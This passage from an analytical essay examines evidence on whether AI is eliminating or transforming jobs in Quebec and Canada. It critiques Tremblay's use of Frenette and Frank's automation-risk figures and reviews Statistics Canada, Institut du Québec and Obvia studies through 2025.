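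The researchers' own interviews don't support that claim very well. One participant gave the example of a robot that would analyse files in place of a human as an ethical issue. Another had built software to help decide who gets a loan. The claim makes more sense as a statement of what ought to happen. Later in the article, they write that human intervention and decisions are essential if AI is to become fairer, but someone could agree with that and still expect employers to automate the decisions.

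They also call AI adoption inevitable, which is surprising from an institutionalist like Tremblay, who would normally expect laws and agreements to influence what employers adopt.

Psyché and Tremblay also wrote a 2024 chapter on the subject, whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence: the transformation of organizations, occupations and skills". Université TÉLUQ's list of her publications puts it on pages 9 to 21 of *Le management à l'ère numérique*, edited by Parent-Rocheleau and Ollier-Malaterre. The publisher's table of contents has no chapter with that title. The most likely match is the opening chapter, on the issues AI raises in the world of work. The title TÉLUQ lists emphasizes transformation, as the 2023 article does, and a short chapter in a book that synthesizes existing knowledge is unlikely to contain a new count of jobs.

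### What the sector figures measure

Tremblay and colleagues list three sectors as more at risk of "job losses" and three as safer, with a percentage for each. They copied the six percentages correctly from Frenette and Frank but mislabelled them. Frenette and Frank estimated the share of workers at high risk of job *transformation*, and they warn that this doesn't necessarily mean a high risk of losing the job.

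Their method builds on two earlier studies. In 2013, Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 American occupations as fully automatable or not. They used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, and concluded that 47% of American workers had jobs at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title can do quite different tasks. After adjusting for this and for differences between workers and firms, they put the American figure at 9%. Any single estimate of this kind therefore warrants caution.

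Frenette and Frank made a similar adjustment for Canada. They used data on 2,267 paid workers from a 2016 survey that recorded how often each person did 25 tasks, such as negotiating, filling in forms or doing physical work. They estimated that 10.6% of Canadian workers were at high risk, defined as a probability of at least 70%, and another 29.1% were at moderate risk, with a probability between 50% and 70%.

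| Industry | Workers at high risk | In the 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 26.6% | More at risk |
| Accommodation and food services | 15.4% | Not listed |
| Transportation and warehousing | 14.5% | Not listed |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 13.4% | More at risk |
| Health care and social assistance | 12.0% | Not listed |
| All workers | 10.6% | Not listed |
| Construction | 8.4% | More at risk |
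| Education | 4.2% | Safer |
| Public administration | 3.7% | Safer |
| Information and culture | 2.8% | Safer |

Construction is in the wrong group because its share is below the national average. Restaurants, hotels and warehouses would have been better examples. The estimates are also rough because the sample is small. With a standard error of 3.8 points, the share for manufacturing could plausibly be from about 19% to 34%.

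Occupation is at least as informative as industry here. Office support workers, who include clerks and receptionists, have the highest share of any occupational group, at 35.7%. The receptionists in the imaginary dental clinic work in health care, where the average is 12.0%, but their risk is probably much closer to other office workers'.

### A thousand manufacturing workers

Frenette and Frank estimate that 266 of every 1,000 manufacturing workers have a high risk of job transformation. This risk is the probability that machines could do the work, and employers still have to decide whether to buy the machines. So neither 266 nor 186 (266 multiplied by the 70% threshold for high risk) is a prediction of layoffs.

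In an invented example, employers buy the machines for 100 of the 266 workers. The other 166 carry on as before because the machines cost too much, the law restricts their use or the firm can't find anyone to run them. Of the 100, 60 learn new tasks in the same job, 25 retire or leave and aren't replaced, and 15 are laid off. That makes 60 transformed jobs and 40 displaced ones, but only 15 layoffs. Different assumptions could give 5 layoffs or 200 from the same starting figure of 26.6%.

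Job losses could also exceed 266. If a competitor with more robots drives a factory out of business, some of the 734 will lose their jobs too. The estimate also has no time frame. Frenette and Frank point out that around 2000, high-tech looked like the employer of the future, but large permanent layoffs soon followed, while construction grew quickly over the next decade.

They give several reasons why employers may not automate work even when they could, including union contracts that forbid layoffs. They found that unionized workers were about as likely as others to be at high risk (11.9% and 10.1%, a difference that isn't statistically significant). The estimate covers only what is technically feasible, not what a union might negotiate, so it doesn't show whether unions can protect jobs. A shorter version of the research, Statistics Canada's *Automation, workers and COVID-19*, adds that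 job transformation may create new jobs or tasks.

### Employment since ChatGPT

Three studies by other researchers provide more recent evidence. The best one for testing whether jobs have disappeared is Mehdi and Frenette's *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), also from Statistics Canada. They used the monthly Labour Force Survey to follow employees in the ten provinces from January 2015 to December 2025, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

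They sorted occupations by exposure and by complementarity, which is how far AI is likely to help a worker instead of replacing them. This gave three groups:

- High exposure and low complementarity, such as data-entry clerks, retail salespeople, accountants and software engineers. These seem the easiest for AI to replace.
- High exposure and high complementarity, such as doctors, nurses and teachers.
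- Low exposure, such as cooks, cashiers and skilled trades.

Employment grew in all three groups. In the jobs that seem easiest to replace, it rose about 10% for men and 5% for women between November 2022 and December 2025. Neither increase differed significantly from growth in the other groups. Vacancies for these jobs fell, but at a similar rate to those for jobs with low exposure.

Young workers did worse than those aged 30 to 49. The number of employees aged 15 to 29 rose by about 5%, while the population of that age grew by 9%. Among people aged 30 to 49, employment rose by about 10% and the population by 11%. However, young workers did no worse in the jobs most open to replacement by AI than in other jobs, so AI isn't an obvious explanation. Employment in programming grew about as fast as in other jobs, but the gains were mostly among programmers aged 30 to 49, and the number under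 30 stagnated.

Mehdi and Frenette don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Over the same three years, Canada was adjusting after the pandemic, taking in many more immigrants and, from early 2025, dealing with trade tensions with the United States. Low-exposure jobs are also an imperfect comparison group because older forms of automation may threaten them. If AI slowed growth in office jobs while robots slowed it elsewhere, the comparison could look much the same as if neither had any effect.

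The study also isn't specific to Quebec. A report from the Institut du Québec, a non-profit research institute, is more useful for understanding the province, though it estimates who is vulnerable rather than who has lost a job.

### Who would have trouble finding other work

Migneault, Braham and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Répercussions de l'automatisation et de l'IA sur la main-d'œuvre au Québec* that about 810,000 people, or 18% of Quebec's labour force, work or are looking for work in 96 vulnerable occupations. They define an occupation as vulnerable if it has a high risk of automation, by robots as well as AI, and the people in it have few ways to move quickly into safer work.

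The second condition improves on exposure alone because two people may face the same chance of automation, but one can move into a related job after a short course and the other would have to start again. According to Migneault and colleagues, 27% of adults over 25 without a diploma are in vulnerable occupations, compared with 8% of university graduates aged 25 and over. Generative AI has made graduates more exposed than before, but they have more transferable skills.

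The 810,000 figure counts everyone in the 96 occupations, including people who are already unemployed and people whose employers will never automate their work, so, like the 26.6%, it is not a forecast of layoffs. Migneault and colleagues think Quebec should worry more about workers who can't move to new jobs than about jobs disappearing, since employers are short of staff. This is sensible as long as the shortage lasts. If AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once, the safer jobs would also become harder to get, and retraining would help less.

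They want governments to support retraining for people who still have jobs, instead of mainly for the unemployed. That would help workers whose jobs change, as Tremblay describes, as well as those about to lose their jobs.

### What unionized workers report

Obvia has since helped gather evidence from workers, which Tremblay's interviews with specialists lacked. Obvia's *L'IA et le travail au Québec* (2026), a briefing note by Parent-Rocheleau, Pasquier and Garneau, summarizes a survey of 4,595 unionized workers in Quebec in the second half of 2025. A committee of eleven union organizations and a team of researchers ran the survey with Obvia's support.

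Nearly 60% of respondents used AI at work at least occasionally, mostly generative AI and mostly for tasks they considered peripheral. Few reported a deep change in their work. Among regular users, 44% said that AI made them more productive and 26% said that it made them less so. The results for workload and stress were also mixed:

| Effect of AI | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 44% | 26% |
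| Workload | 42% | 17% |
| Stress | 28% | 27% |

Professionals and people with more education tended to report the benefits. About a fifth of respondents had no choice about working with AI. This group had less education, worked more often in industrial and technical jobs, and reported heavier workloads and more stress. So when AI changes jobs instead of eliminating them, the result isn't always good for workers. Only 12% agreed that employees had been consulted before AI was introduced.

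About 18% feared that AI would replace them. This fear was most common among industrial workers and those with less education, although in most recent forecasts AI threatens office and skilled jobs more. The workers' fears are closer to the sector figures in Tremblay's article, where manufacturing ranks highest. They may have reason to worry even if they are wrong about AI, because a factory worker can lose a job to a robot that uses very little AI.

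The survey can't show how many jobs AI has eliminated. Its sample isn't random, 68% of respondents were women, and the public sector, health and education had the most respondents. These respondents have union protection and often work in sectors that Frenette and Frank found to be fairly safe. More importantly, a survey of workers is likely to miss people who have already lost their jobs, and it misses those who were never hired.

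### The case for displacement

Large job losses could still follow, because these results describe years when most employers had done little with AI. According to Mehdi and Frenette, only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–2025, up from 6% a year earlier. In both years, about 6% of the businesses using AI said it had led them to reduce employment. The share of all businesses reporting such cuts therefore roughly doubled, from about 0.4% to 0.7%. That share is still tiny, but it could grow quickly if adoption does.

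Some jobs may also be lost to AI without layoffs. The stagnation among programmers under 30 is consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners because of AI, but a weak market for technology jobs could also explain it.

The best argument, though, is that AI can eliminate a job without taking over all of its tasks. In the dental clinic, software had already taken over 36 of the three receptionists' 105 hours a week. Each receptionist still spent 9 hours on insurance claims. Suppose AI prepares the claims and each receptionist spends only one hour checking the results and deciding difficult cases. That frees another 24 hours and leaves 45 hours of work, enough for about 1.3 receptionists. People still make every difficult decision, as Tremblay and colleagues expect, but the clinic has little use for a third receptionist and only part-time work for a second.

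### The case for transformation

The clinic might not dismiss anyone. If faster service attracts more patients, the clinic will need some of those hours back. On a larger scale, Frenette and Frank describe how computers replaced some jobs built on routine calculation, such as bookkeeping, but created considerably more jobs that complemented the technology, such as programming.

Most occupations are also hard to automate completely. Frenette and Frank cite another McKinsey report from 2017, which found that existing technology could automate almost half of work activities but fewer than 5% of occupations entirely. An employer who automates half of a job still needs someone for the other half, and may find it easier to give that person new tasks than to reorganize the whole office.

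The employment record is the strongest evidence for this view. Three years after ChatGPT came out, Canada had more people in the occupations that seemed easiest to replace, and about 94% of businesses using AI reported that it had not reduced their employment. The unionized workers in Obvia's survey mostly described small changes to their work. "Some jobs lost, many changed" is a fair description of the period up to the end of 2025, and the evidence supports Tremblay's general position better than it supports the figures she used to argue for it.

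Tremblay's conclusion is less convincing as a forecast. The evidence that AI transforms jobs comes from a period of low adoption, and the argument from past technologies depends on new work appearing faster than AI learns to do it. Obvia's 2025 brief to the labour ministry cites researchers who want to move beyond the choice between AI that augments people and AI that replaces them. This is good advice because the same software can help one receptionist and make another unnecessary.

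### Whether analysis and decisions are still safe

Mehdi and Frenette leave out more advanced AI that could think and act autonomously. That omission matters because AI agents can now do multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. In January 2025, Migneault and colleagues described AI as on its way to matching people at complex, non-repetitive tasks such as writing computer code. Such work requires a lot of analysis, so it is no longer safe to assume that people will keep doing the analysis.

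Mehdi and Frenette's classification already suggested this. It puts accountants and economists, who spend much of their time on analysis, in the same group as data-entry clerks. Doctors and teachers are in the group that AI seems more likely to help. Their work also involves analysis, but it depends more on dealing with people in person, and doctors are responsible for other people's health.

Decision-making may therefore be safer from automation than analysis when someone has to answer for the result. A hospital may require a doctor to approve a diagnosis even if the software is usually right. But this protection comes from law, custom and what patients will accept, not from a limit on the technology, and governments or employers can change the rules.

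Some decisions appear to have already moved to software. In Obvia's survey, 22% of respondents said that algorithms monitored or coordinated their work, which is traditionally a supervisor's job. Many didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system made a mistake. An employee who has thirty seconds to approve each of the software's recommendations would still formally make the decisions, but this is not the kind of job that Tremblay and colleagues had in mind.
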